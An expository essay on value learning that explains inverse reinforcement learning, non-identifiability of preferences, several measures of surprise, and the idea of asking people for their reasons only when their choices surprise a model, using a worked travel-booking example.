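# Asking people for reasons only when their actions surprise a model of their values

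## Learning what a person values from choices and from reasons

Value learning is the attempt to work out what a person cares about from evidence, so that an AI system can act on it without a hand-written list of goals. The most plentiful evidence is behaviour, such as what people buy, how they travel and which option they click. People can also say why they did something if asked, but answering takes time and patience, so a system cannot ask about every action. One proposal is to ask only when a person does something that was improbable under the system's model of their values.

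Take an invented case. Ana has an assistant that books her travel. Its data on her trips cover price and duration and nothing else, and from her past bookings it has built a model of how she trades one against the other. For her next trip the flight is cheaper and much faster than the train, and the model gives a 95% chance that she will fly. She books the slow train. At least five things could explain this:

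1. A slip. She meant to tap the flight and tapped the row below it.
2. A habit. She uses the rail website every week for short journeys, opened it as usual, and had booked before comparing anything.
3. A circumstance the assistant cannot see. She has an ear infection and her doctor told her not to fly this week.
4. A false belief. She thinks the airport staff are on strike, but the strike ended yesterday.
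5. A value the model lacks. She wants to cut her emissions, and no combination of price and duration can express that.

The booking record is the same in all five cases, but the assistant should respond differently to each. If the booking was a slip, it should offer to rebook. If Ana had an ear infection, it should go back to suggesting flights once she has recovered. If she cares about emissions, it should start showing her trains for every trip.

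### Fitting a value model to behaviour

The standard technique for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the machine-learning version to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, and show that economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under another name. In the largest real-world application they know of, researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved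 route quality by 16 to 24%.

Ana's case needs only two parameters. The designer picks the features, here price and hours, and gives each an unknown weight; the utility of a trip is the weighted sum. A choice model then turns utilities into probabilities. The fitting procedure looks for the weights under which the bookings Ana really made come out as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. (For decisions with long consequences the procedure must also work out how today's action affects later rewards, and that is where most of the computing goes. A single booking can do without it.)

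The usual choice model in machine learning is the Boltzmann model:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U(a'))}$$

Here U(a) is the expected utility of option a, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option's probability approaches 1. With two options the formula comes down to a statement about odds:

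$$\ln \frac{P(\text{fly})}{P(\text{train})} = \beta\,[\,U(\text{fly}) - U(\text{train})\,]$$

Suppose the train costs Ana 30 euros more and takes eight hours longer, and the fitted weights are 0.01 per euro and 0.33 per hour. The flight's utility is then higher by 0.30 + 2.64 = 2.94, or about ln 19. With β = 1, the odds of flying are 19 to 1, so the train has a 5% chance. With the same utility gap, that chance is about 0.3% if β is 2 and about 19% if β is 0.5. The train's probability therefore depends on how reliably the designer assumes Ana chooses. Her bookings cannot determine β separately from the weights, because the formula uses only the product of β and the utility gap. Someone who cared twice as much about money and time but had half the β would make each choice with the same probability.

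The 5% can also be interpreted in two ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common reading in AI research, which is that people choose roughly in line with their preferences, with some noise. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually take the same formula to mean that the person always chooses the best option, and that the choice looks random only because the person can see things the analyst cannot. Ana's choice of the train is a lapse under the first reading, while under the second she chose it because of the ear infection. Both readings give the same probabilities, so a good fit is not evidence for one over the other.

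### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Some of the ambiguity is mild. An analyst can infer only differences in value between options from choice probabilities, and Rawat and Rust show that families of reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour when the environment changes. An analyst can even get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, but this merely restates the behaviour. Observing people in more varied settings helps. The survey cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

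Other gaps arise when the person's behaviour shows little about how much a feature matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, gives each feature its own β. When a feature's β is close to zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely whatever weight the feature has. Ana's assistant would similarly learn little about how much she cares about price if her options had always cost within a few cents of each other.

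All of this assumes that the observer knows how the person gets from values to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, which makes the problem much harder. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly and wants to find the pair behind it. Any pair with p(R) = π fits, and watching the person longer cannot rule any of these pairs out, because the observer already knows what the person does in every situation.

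Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and output π regardless. Applied to Ana, with her full policy in hand, the following descriptions all fit:

- She wants cheap, quick, low-emission trips and is fairly good at arranging them.
- She wants nothing, and simply carries out the list.
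- In every situation she wants exactly the thing she does, and does it.
- She wants expensive, slow, dirty trips and is terrible at getting them.

The Boltzmann formula allows even the last description. Replacing U with −U and β with −β leaves their product unchanged, and therefore every probability. Everyone assumes β is positive, but nothing in the bookings requires it to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the object. Any pair that fits contains everything needed to compute the policy (run p on R), so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The silly pairs, such as wanting nothing and carrying out the list, amount to the policy plus a few lines of code,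 so their complexity is at or near the minimum. Flipping both signs also takes almost no code, so the flipped pair is about as simple as the original. These results assume a programming language in which such small operations are short to write, which is hard to object to.

They conjecture that the sensible description of Ana is more complex than the silly ones, and they give arguments for this. A sensible description has to contain precise facts about her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine less. They argue that the policy does not contain these facts. The conjecture seems plausible to me given the psychology they cite, but the problem remains even if it is false. The sign-flipped pair is as simple as the true one either way, and an assistant that picked it would work against Ana on every trip.

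*(Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read "The conjecture seems plausible on the psychology they cite, but little hangs on it: the sign-flipped pair ties with the true one either way, and an assistant that picked it would work against Ana on every trip.")*

Only an assumption from outside the data can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a positive β is one of them. People evidently have many such assumptions, since they infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. The essay *Humans interpreting humans* tries to state one: one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the real ones. The reason it gives is that people use much the same mental machinery to assess themselves and each other.

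### What a stated reason could add

A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows where a reason might help. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out her chances from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his manner that he had the better hand. Either motive explains the call, though in the first case she wants to win the hand and in the second she wants to lose it. Examining the computation inside Alice could distinguish the two, because one relies on the cards and the other on Bob's behaviour. Asking her why she called is an easier way to try to find out which she used.

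If Ana answers "I'm trying to cut my emissions", the assistant gets evidence for one explanation over the other four and learns of a feature that was missing from its model. It could not get either from another booking.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested how much reasons help a model choose between explanations that fit the same choices. Their simulated robot arm learned from pairs of movements in which the better one was labelled. In the picking task, the better movement always went to the larger cube, which was always red, so size and colour explained the labels equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours. A model trained only on the picking choices ranked 54% of the new pairs correctly, close to guessing. Adding choices from a second task, where the larger cube was blue, raised this to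 60%. Adding the reason, that the cube was larger, raised it to 82%, and attaching reasons to only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%.

That last figure is encouraging for a method that asks rarely. The gains were uneven, though. With four tasks, the same method did slightly worse on pulling than a model without reasons (86% against 91%). The reasons were also synthetic and correct by construction. The model could already represent size, so the experiment is closer to deciding between price and duration than to discovering emissions.

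A real person's answer is also behaviour, so the theorem about planners applies to it as much as to bookings. Whatever values we attribute to Ana, some planner would make her say that she is cutting her emissions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider letting people's own assessments decide, but reject the idea, partly because those assessments change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. To learn from the answer, the assistant has to assume that Ana knows something about what moved her and is willing to report it, and that it understands her words as she meant them. People can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but they already make these assumptions about each other, and these seem easier to defend than the assumption that Ana cares only about price and duration.

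### Asking about the improbable

The rule of surprise-triggered asking is simple to state. After each action, the system checks what probability the value model had given it. If that probability was below a threshold, the system asks for the person's reason; otherwise it does not ask. With a threshold of 10%, Ana's train booking prompts a question and a flight would not have. (Probability is only the plainest of several measures of surprise.)

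People also tend to ask why when something surprises them. In *When People Ask "Why" Questions* (1981), Wong and Weiner reported five experiments in which participants noted the questions that came to mind after real or imagined outcomes. Participants searched for causes most when an outcome was both bad and unexpected. To test whether badness or unexpectedness explained this, Kanazawa's *Outcome or expectancy?* (1992) varied the two separately with 44 participants and found that only unexpectedness had an independent effect on spontaneous causal thinking. In a second experiment with 100 people, whether the outcome was good or bad affected only causal thinking that was not spontaneous.

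Young children also tend to explain surprising events before expected ones. Legare, Gelman and Wellman (2010), in *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning*, taught 48 children aged three to five that some blocks switch on a light box and others do nothing. Then they put two blocks on two boxes at once. One block behaved as its appearance suggested and the other did not, and the experimenter asked "Why did that happen?" without pointing to either. The children explained the unexpected result first on 80% of trials. A third of them offered an explanation before anyone asked, and these explanations mostly began with the unexpected result too.

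Light boxes are very different from Ana's values, but a later study by Legare, Schult and colleagues (2016), *Young children revise explanations in response to new evidence*, found the same tendency when the surprise concerned a person's preferences. A more serious difference is that the blocks behaved in a way that contradicted something the children had just learned. The 2010 paper distinguishes inconsistent outcomes from merely improbable ones, and a 5% event is improbable without contradicting anything. The children also explained many expected outcomes, although they gave priority to surprising ones.

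So far, the evidence involving machines is about people wanting explanations from robots, rather than the reverse. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, showed 33 people written scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something odd, such as opening the dishwasher when the user expected it to fetch the cups first. Across 120 responses, each extra point on a five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The researchers then made surprise the trigger for a robot's explanations. The robot explains an action that is not on a list of expected next steps, then adds the action to the list.

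Participants rated explanations that named the relevant circumstances at 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, and explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal at 1.6. They had set the robot's task in the scenario, so they already knew its goal but not the circumstances. Ana's assistant, however, cannot assume that it knows her goal. A friend who had heard her talk about emissions might not ask about the train, and would have been more puzzled by a flight.

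## What makes an action surprising to a model

How surprising an action is depends on what the observer expected, as Ana's friend and her assistant show, and on how surprise is measured. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions and sorts them into four groups. They measure how improbable an observation was, how much it changed the observer's beliefs, how badly it clashed with a confident belief, or how strongly it suggests that the world has changed. The choice matters for surprise-triggered asking because the same booking can score high on one measure and zero on another.

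### Four measures

The 10% threshold uses the plainest measure, surprisal:

$$S(a) = -\log_2 P(a)$$

An action's surprisal is −log₂ P(a), measured in bits, where P(a) is the probability the model gave action a beforehand. Each extra bit halves the probability. The model gave a 5% probability to Ana taking the train, so that action has a surprisal of 4.32 bits. A flight, at 95%, would have had a surprisal of 0.07 bits. The 10% threshold corresponds to 3.32 bits. One minus the probability would work just as well, since Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it always ranks events in the same order as surprisal.

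An event can be very improbable and still teach the observer nothing. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, gives the example of static on a television screen. Any particular frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so every frame has a very high surprisal. But static surprises the viewer only for the first few seconds, when it may mean that something has broken. After that, the viewer expects random dots, and new frames don't change the viewer's beliefs. Baldi therefore proposed measuring surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs.

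A value model has beliefs in this sense if it spreads probability over several hypotheses about what Ana wants. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising them: multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to what she did, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. If P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the booking and P(h | a) its probability afterwards, Bayesian surprise is

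$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid a)}{P(h)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, and it is zero when the beliefs have not moved. (Baldi and the taxonomy both take the divergence in the other direction, of the old beliefs from the new. The numbers differ, but the measure is zero in the same cases.)

Bayesian surprise shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose the hypotheses are the possible rates at which Ana takes the train. If the model's estimate of 5% rests on the equivalent of 20 past trips, one more train booking raises it to 9.5%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.57 bits. If it rests on 1,000 trips, the booking raises it to 5.1%, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.014 bits. Surprisal is 4.32 bits in both cases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, call this stubbornness and object that it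 can hide rare but important events. A well-supported estimate should often be hard to move, but if Ana changed her mind about flying last month, a thousand older trips would outweigh the first sign of it.

Confidence-corrected surprise is one attempt to deal with this. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, start from the difference between unlikely and unexpected. Parking at a shopping centre next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate is a very unlikely event, but it surprises nobody, because nobody expected anything else. To be surprised, they argue, one has to be committed to a belief. In another of their examples, two colleagues each give a candidate for chief executive a 25% chance. One of them firmly expects somebody else to get the job, and the other has no idea who will. If the candidate wins, the colleague with the firm expectation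 is more surprised. Their formula is

$$S_{\text{CC}}(a) = \sum_h P(h)\, \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{P_{\text{flat}}(h \mid a)}$$

Here P_flat(h | a) is the probability of hypothesis h after seeing only this one action, starting with every hypothesis equally probable. The measure is the gap between the model's current beliefs and this distribution. For the train booking, the gap is 7.0 bits after the model has seen 20 trips and 8.5 bits after 1,000, so confidence now raises the score instead of lowering it. But it also raises the score of an ordinary flight, from 2.0 bits to 4.2. A designer who used this measure would have to keep adjusting the threshold as the data came in.

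Change-point surprise compares the model's current prediction with the one it would have made before it had any data on Ana:

$$S_{\text{CP}}(a) = \frac{P_0(a)}{P(a)}$$

P₀(a) is the probability of the action under the model's starting beliefs. A ratio well above 1 means that those beliefs predict the booking better than the model's current ones, which is some evidence that what it has learned about her is out of date. Modirshanechi and colleagues call this ratio the Bayes Factor surprise and show how to combine it with the background chance of a change to calculate how far the model should return to its starting beliefs.

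### Three bookings with the same surprisal

If three versions of Ana's assistant each gave the train a 5% chance, her booking would have a surprisal of 4.32 bits for all of them.

- Case A: the assistant has a single hypothesis, which is that Ana takes the train on one trip in twenty, at random. The hypothesis is true.
- Case B: the assistant has two hypotheses. "Wants speed" has a probability of 0.95 and gives the train a 1% chance. "Wants low emissions" has a probability of 0.05 and gives the train an 81% chance.
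- Case C: Ana cares about emissions, but the assistant's hypotheses are all about how she trades price against time, and every one of them gives the train 5%.

In case B the train's overall chance was 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05. The emissions hypothesis supplied 0.0405 of that, so its probability after the booking is 0.0405 / 0.05, or 81%. (That this equals the chance it gave the train is an accident of the numbers.) The Bayesian surprise is

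$$0.81 \log_2 \frac{0.81}{0.05} + 0.19 \log_2 \frac{0.19}{0.95} \approx 2.81 \text{ bits}$$

or 2.00 bits in Baldi's direction. In case A the assistant has no rival hypothesis to turn to. In case C it has several, but the booking was equally probable under all of them, so Bayes' theorem returns the probabilities it started with.

| | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise | Change-point surprise |
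|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random variation | 4.32 bits | 0 | 0, as for a flight | 1 |
| B: a value the model can express | 4.32 bits | 2.81 bits | 5.75 bits | 8.2 |
| C: a value the model cannot express | 4.32 bits | 0 | the same as for a flight | 1 |

The change-point figure for case B assumes that the assistant began with its two hypotheses equally probable. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that Ana had changed, a ratio of 8.2 raises it to about 8%. In case C the ratio has to be 1, because the train has a 5% probability under every hypothesis and therefore under any mixture of them. The confidence-corrected score in case C depends on how confident the assistant was, but not on whether Ana took the train or flew.

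*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an identity in which surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which is how improbable the action still is, on average, under the revised beliefs. In case B, the 4.32 bits of surprisal consist of 2.81 bits of Bayesian surprise and a remainder of 1.51 bits. In cases A and C, Bayesian surprise is 0 and the remainder is the full 4.32 bits, so the booking is as puzzling after the update as before it. In general, an observation that is improbable under both of two models does not help to choose between them, and its Bayesian surprise is very low however high its surprisal (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013, *Novelty or Surprise?*).

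A surprising outcome sometimes gives no reason to change one's beliefs. *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* describes an experiment in which participants saw a shape and heard a tone, and then won or lost money. At any time only one of the two cues predicted the outcome, with 90% reliability, and the participants had to work out which. If both cues pointed to a win and the participant lost, the loss had a 10% chance whichever cue was reliable, so it gave no reason to shift trust from one cue to the other. If the shape had pointed to a win and the tone to a loss, the same loss would have been good evidence that the tone was the reliable cue. Someone who changed their mind after every unexpected loss would do badly at this task.

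Case C has the same arithmetic, but there the lack of movement in the assistant's beliefs is a failure. Either measure of surprise is therefore a flawed trigger for asking. An assistant that asks whenever surprisal is high will question Ana about slips and random variation as readily as about her values. One that asks whenever Bayesian surprise is high will ignore random variation, but also every action that comes from a value its model cannot express. A reason would add most for those actions. In case B the assistant had already moved from 5% to 81% on the emissions hypothesis without asking, while in case C it could only find out that emissions matter by asking.

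Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that the two kinds of measure often behave alike in practice, so the choice between them may make little difference for many actions, but it is crucial in case C. Baldi recognised the problem when he proposed the measure. He wrote that a model may still be bad once the data stop being surprising, because the whole class of models could need an overhaul. He added that nobody had yet successfully modelled how people judge a model unsatisfactory when they have no alternative to it.

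A system that can write new hypotheses in ordinary language is less confined. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), by Agarwal and colleagues, describes one that uses Bayesian surprise to decide which scientific hypotheses to pursue. It queries a language model many times about whether a hypothesis is true, runs a test on the data, then repeats the queries with the result included. The counts of "true" answers before and after the test give two belief distributions, and the system favours hypotheses for which these differ a lot. A similar assistant might generate the hypothesis "wants low emissions", which would turn case C into case B. Bayesian surprise still couldn't register emissions until the assistant had generated a hypothesis about them.

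### Thresholds and calibration

A designer who sets the threshold at 10% presumably wants questions to be rare, but how rare they are depends on the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if things it assigns a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the assistant assigns a 5% chance to Ana taking the train on each of 100 trips. If it is calibrated, she will take the train on about five of them, and it will ask about those. If she takes the train on 20, it will ask four times as often as the designer intended. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the assistant assigns the train a 15% chance when the true rate is 2%, that probability is above the threshold, so it never asks about the train.

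A wrong β can change whether the assistant asks a question. Ana's booking would prompt one at β = 1 or β = 2 but not at β = 0.5, where the train's probability rises above the threshold. Enough data on Ana's own trips will correct the error, because the data determine the product of β and the utility gap. An assistant that takes its weights from other travellers and guesses a β for Ana does not get this correction.

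The model also has to account for what it has already learned. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) criticises AutoDiscovery for measuring surprise against a fixed prior. AutoDiscovery judges each hypothesis by what the language model believed at the start and ignores discoveries made earlier in the same search, so it can keep rewarding results it should by then expect. When the researchers let the prior beliefs change with the evidence, those beliefs could move closer to what the experiments then showed. An assistant with the same fault would ask Ana why she took the train, learn that it was because of her emissions, and still find her next train trip just as surprising.

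Checking calibration can also separate case A from case C, provided there are enough trips. Wang, Zeng and colleagues complain that surprisal and Bayesian surprise both judge one observation at a time, and Ana's bookings show what that can miss. If the train really has a 5% chance each time, the surprisal of her bookings should average 0.29 bits over a long run. If she takes the train on 16 of her next 20 trips and the assistant goes on giving it 5%, the average is 3.47 bits. Something is wrong with the model, even though no single booking could have shown it. (A fall in the β that best fits her recent trips would be another warning.)

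This check works only if the missing value changes how often Ana takes the train. Suppose one flight in twenty uses an old aircraft that burns more fuel, at the usual price and duration, and Ana takes the train on exactly those trips. The assistant's 5% prediction is then correct on average. Its surprisal averages 0.29 bits, as expected, and her choices look random to an assistant that sees only price and duration. With a calibrated model, the threshold means what the designer intended, but the model can still lack the value that explains every surprising trip.

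### When there are many options

Ana was choosing between two options. Suppose the assistant also orders her books, and a hundred books are equally likely to appeal to her. Whichever one she picks had a 1% chance, so its surprisal is 6.64 bits, well above the train's. With a 10% threshold, the assistant would ask her about every book she picked. It would do the same with any list of more than ten equally good options.

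Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, trace this observation to Weaver, who pointed out in 1948 that a bridge player can receive any of more than 635 billion hands. Every deal is therefore wildly improbable, and almost none of them is surprising. What matters is that the probability is small compared with those of the alternatives. Good's correction, from 1956, is to subtract the surprisal that the model expected on average:

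$$S_{\text{Good}}(a) = -\log_2 P(a) - H, \qquad H = -\sum_{a'} P(a') \log_2 P(a')$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction. For the hundred books it is 6.64 bits, so the corrected surprise of any book is zero. For the choice between train and flight it is 0.29 bits, so the corrected surprise of the train is about 4.0 bits. With a threshold of 3 bits, the person would now be asked for reasons after choosing the train, but not after choosing any of the books.

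Another option is to compare the action with the likeliest one. The train was 19 times less likely than the flight, a gap of 4.25 bits, and the gap for each of the books is again zero. This measure suits a Boltzmann choice model well, because the gap is then β times the difference in utility between the best option and the chosen one, converted into bits. It therefore measures how much Ana gave up according to the model, and adding more options to the list does not change it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues object to a measure of this kind, arguing that only an omniscient observer could know the likeliest outcome. The objection is reasonable when the possible outcomes are open-ended, but a travel assistant has the list of fares.

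A designer who mainly wants to limit the number of questions could use the tail-area probability, which Good recommended later. It is the total probability of all the options that were no likelier than the chosen one. For the train it is 5%, and for any of the hundred books it is 100%. If the model is calibrated, an assistant that asks only when the tail area is 5% or less will ask on at most 5% of occasions, however many options there are. Bunescu and Uduehi describe a flaw. If one book is slightly less likely than the other 99, its tail area drops from 100% to about 1%, and the assistant asks about a choice that was practically as likely as any other. Howard's s-value avoids this jump by adding up how much more probable each likelier option was than the chosen one. It is 0.90 for the train and close to zero for the slightly less likely book.

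These corrections do not always beat plain surprisal. Bunescu and Uduehi tested several of them on words that made a headline funny or formed a fresh metaphor, mixed in with words from ordinary news. Surprisal identified the creative words at least as well as any corrected measure, and combining the two kinds of measure worked best. Deciding which of Ana's choices to ask about is a different task, but the result is a reason to keep surprisal as one of the inputs.

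A harder problem is deciding what counts as one option. Suppose that 95 of the hundred books are crime novels and five are cookbooks, each with a 1% chance, and Ana orders a cookbook. Surprisal and all the corrections above give it the same score as a crime novel. Yet the chance that she would order any cookbook was 5%, the same as the chance of the train. Barto and colleagues report a similar example from Palm. A lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is as probable as any other draw, but it astonishes people because so few draws fit such a simple description. The description that matters also varies with the observer. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* that it makes very little difference to a viewer who understands no English whether the television is showing CNN or the BBC.

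The designer can compute surprisal for groups of options instead of single ones, and then the cookbook stands out. But somebody has to choose the groups, and the assistant can form them only from features it has. So Ana's assistant can detect that she has picked an unusually slow or expensive trip, but not an unusually clean one.

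## The argument for asking only about surprising actions

An assistant with no data on emissions can still notice that a prediction failed. When Ana books the train, it does not know what moved her, but it knows which booking to ask about. The case for surprise-triggered asking builds on this and has four premises:

1. People have little attention to spare, so the system must let most actions pass without a question.
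2. An action that the value model expected teaches it little.
3. An action that surprises the value model often marks an error about the person's values.
4. The person can say what the error is.

If all four premises hold, a system that can ask only a few questions should ask about surprising actions. The section "What being asked for reasons costs and changes" examines the claim about attention, and "What a stated reason is worth as evidence" examines whether people can name the error. Sometimes they can't. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted help with an email, but urgency did not predict what they wanted. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that no other way of choosing questions does better, which "Expected actions and other ways to choose questions" examines.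 The other two premises on the list are about what can be learned from actions.

### What an expected action teaches

In case B, where the assistant already had a hypothesis that Ana wants low emissions, the train booking had a Bayesian surprise of 2.81 bits. A flight would have lowered the probability of that hypothesis only from 5% to 1%, a surprise of 0.036 bits. Although flights are 19 times as common as train bookings, they account for only about a fifth of what the assistant can expect to learn from a trip.

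Evidence from repeated flights does accumulate. After three in a row, the probability of the emissions hypothesis falls to about 0.04%, and one train booking would then raise it only to 3%. So the assistant has to record expected actions even if it never asks about them. Surprise-triggered asking allows this because it restricts only the questions.

If the model includes no hypothesis about emissions, as in case C, the assistant can't learn from either booking whether emissions matter to Ana without an answer from her.

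### Learning only from mistakes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) provides the best theoretical support for learning from surprises. In the paper, a learner acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks. The learner knows each task's goal, such as parking a car, but not the concerns the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. For each task, the learner proposes a way of acting. The person accepts the proposal if, by their own values, it is worse than the best one by less than a tolerance ε. Otherwise the proposal surprises the person, who shows the learner what they would have done.

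The learner represents the person's concerns as d weights, each between −1 and 1. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing all the combinations of weights that it still considers possible, and acts as if the combination at the centre were the true one. A correction shows that the true weights favour the person's choice over the learner's. The weights at the centre did not, so the learner can discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that is left and carries on. Every correction shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, and no correction rules out a small region around the true weights. The corrections must therefore run out, after at most

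$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

of them. With two weights and ε = 0.1 that is 48 corrections, and with ten weights it is 1,064. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so a learner with two weights could act for someone ten thousand times and still surprise them at most 48 times. Amin and colleagues also show that in the worst case no learner can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε).

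A learner can make few mistakes without having found the person's values. If every task is the same, it can copy the first correction forever and learn almost nothing about the weights. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate must be accurate once no possible task could produce another mistake, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks cannot ensure that it reaches that point. Likewise, an assistant might stop surprising Ana just because her trips are all alike.

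The proof assumes that the person's values stay fixed, that the learner knows everything about each task except those values, and that the d features cover everything the person cares about. Most importantly, it assumes that the person acts optimally, meaning they judge every proposal correctly and demonstrate the best available action by their own values. A single mistake in a demonstration can rule out the true weights, and the procedure has no way to restore them.

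The person must also inspect every proposal, so the method reduces the need for demonstrations more than the need for attention. Amin and colleagues reply that the person only has to answer yes or no, and that a shortfall nobody notices arguably should not count as a mistake.

In a more realistic version, the learner and the person each produce a single run of behaviour instead of a complete plan. The person then demonstrates from the point where the learner went wrong, because a new run from the start might never reach the problem. Asking Ana "why the train?" has a similar advantage over asking her to talk about travel in general. Chance affects any single run, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

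In both versions, the person is the one surprised. Surprise-triggered asking reverses the roles, which weakens the premise that surprises mark errors about values. If the assistant books a flight and Ana objects, she has compared the booking with what she wants, so under Amin and colleagues' assumptions the assistant must have her values wrong. When Ana's own booking surprises the assistant, the booking differs from the model's prediction, but a slip or an ear infection could have caused the mismatch even if the model has her values right.

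Online inverse linear optimization, a related line of research, is closer to Ana's assistant in this respect, because the learner predicts what the person will choose before seeing the choice. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) gives a simple argument for why the learner can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose a reader has a fixed ranking of ten authors and always borrows the three highest-ranked authors on the shelf. If the learner predicts the wrong three, it must have had at least one pair of authors in the wrong order. The reader's choice reveals the right order for that pair, and the learner never gets it wrong again. There are 45 pairs, so the learner can be wrong at most 45 times. Choosing the estimate more cleverly lowers this limit to about 33.

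*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) tests the premise about expected actions more directly, with learners that change nothing after a correct prediction. These learners still make only finitely many mistakes if some set of weights scores the person's choice above every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every situation. For one of the methods, skipping the update makes no difference, because the update after a correct prediction was already zero. However, the margin can shrink exponentially as features are added, so the number of mistakes, though finite, may be very large. Kitaoka also assumes that people's choices contain no noise.

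Others have relaxed that assumption. They measure the learner's total loss, which is how far its suggestions fall short of the person's actual choices, added up over all rounds:

- Oki and Sakaue's learner watches for contradictions. If one choice implies that author A ranks above B and another implies the reverse, at least one of them was not the person's best option, so the learner discards its orderings and starts again. With C such choices, the bound on total loss is multiplied by C + 1.
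- Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove a bound that grows with the square root of the total value the person loses through poor choices.
- Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, bound the total loss by a multiple of d however long the process runs, with a proof that an AI system found. The person need not choose the best option, only one at least as good as the learner's suggestion. Choices that fail even this test add a term proportional to the total size of the errors, but the designer has to set an upper limit on that total in advance.

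These results are weaker when errors occur at a steady rate than when they are occasional. If Ana slips or follows a habit on 5% of her trips, she makes about 5 errors in 100 trips and 50 in 1,000, so Oki and Sakaue's bound keeps growing for as long as she travels. Sakaue and colleagues' bound is affected least, because the average loss per trip still shrinks towards zero.

A value missing from the model causes a different problem. Amin and colleagues allow negative weights, so if the model includes only price and duration and Ana chooses the slower, more expensive train, the learner would move its estimate towards her liking expense and long journeys. After enough train bookings, it would rank a flight with a long stopover above a direct one.

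### How often a surprise marks a missing value

Everything now depends on how often a surprising action really comes from a value that the model lacks. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the answer depends on its parts. Suppose that price and duration decide 85% of Ana's trips in the way the assistant has modelled, slips included. Habit decides 6%, a circumstance or belief that the assistant cannot see decides another 6%, and a missing value decides 3%. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance of each explanation after a booking:

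| What decided the trip | Before the booking | Chance of the train | After a train booking | After a flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and duration, as modelled | 85% | 5% | 34% | 92% |
| Habit | 6% | 50% | 24% | 3% |
| Unseen circumstance | 6% | 50% | 24% | 3% |
| Missing value | 3% | 80% | 19% | 0.7% |

For the missing value, the product is 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024. The four products add up to 0.1265, so the missing value's share is 0.024 / 0.1265, or 19%.

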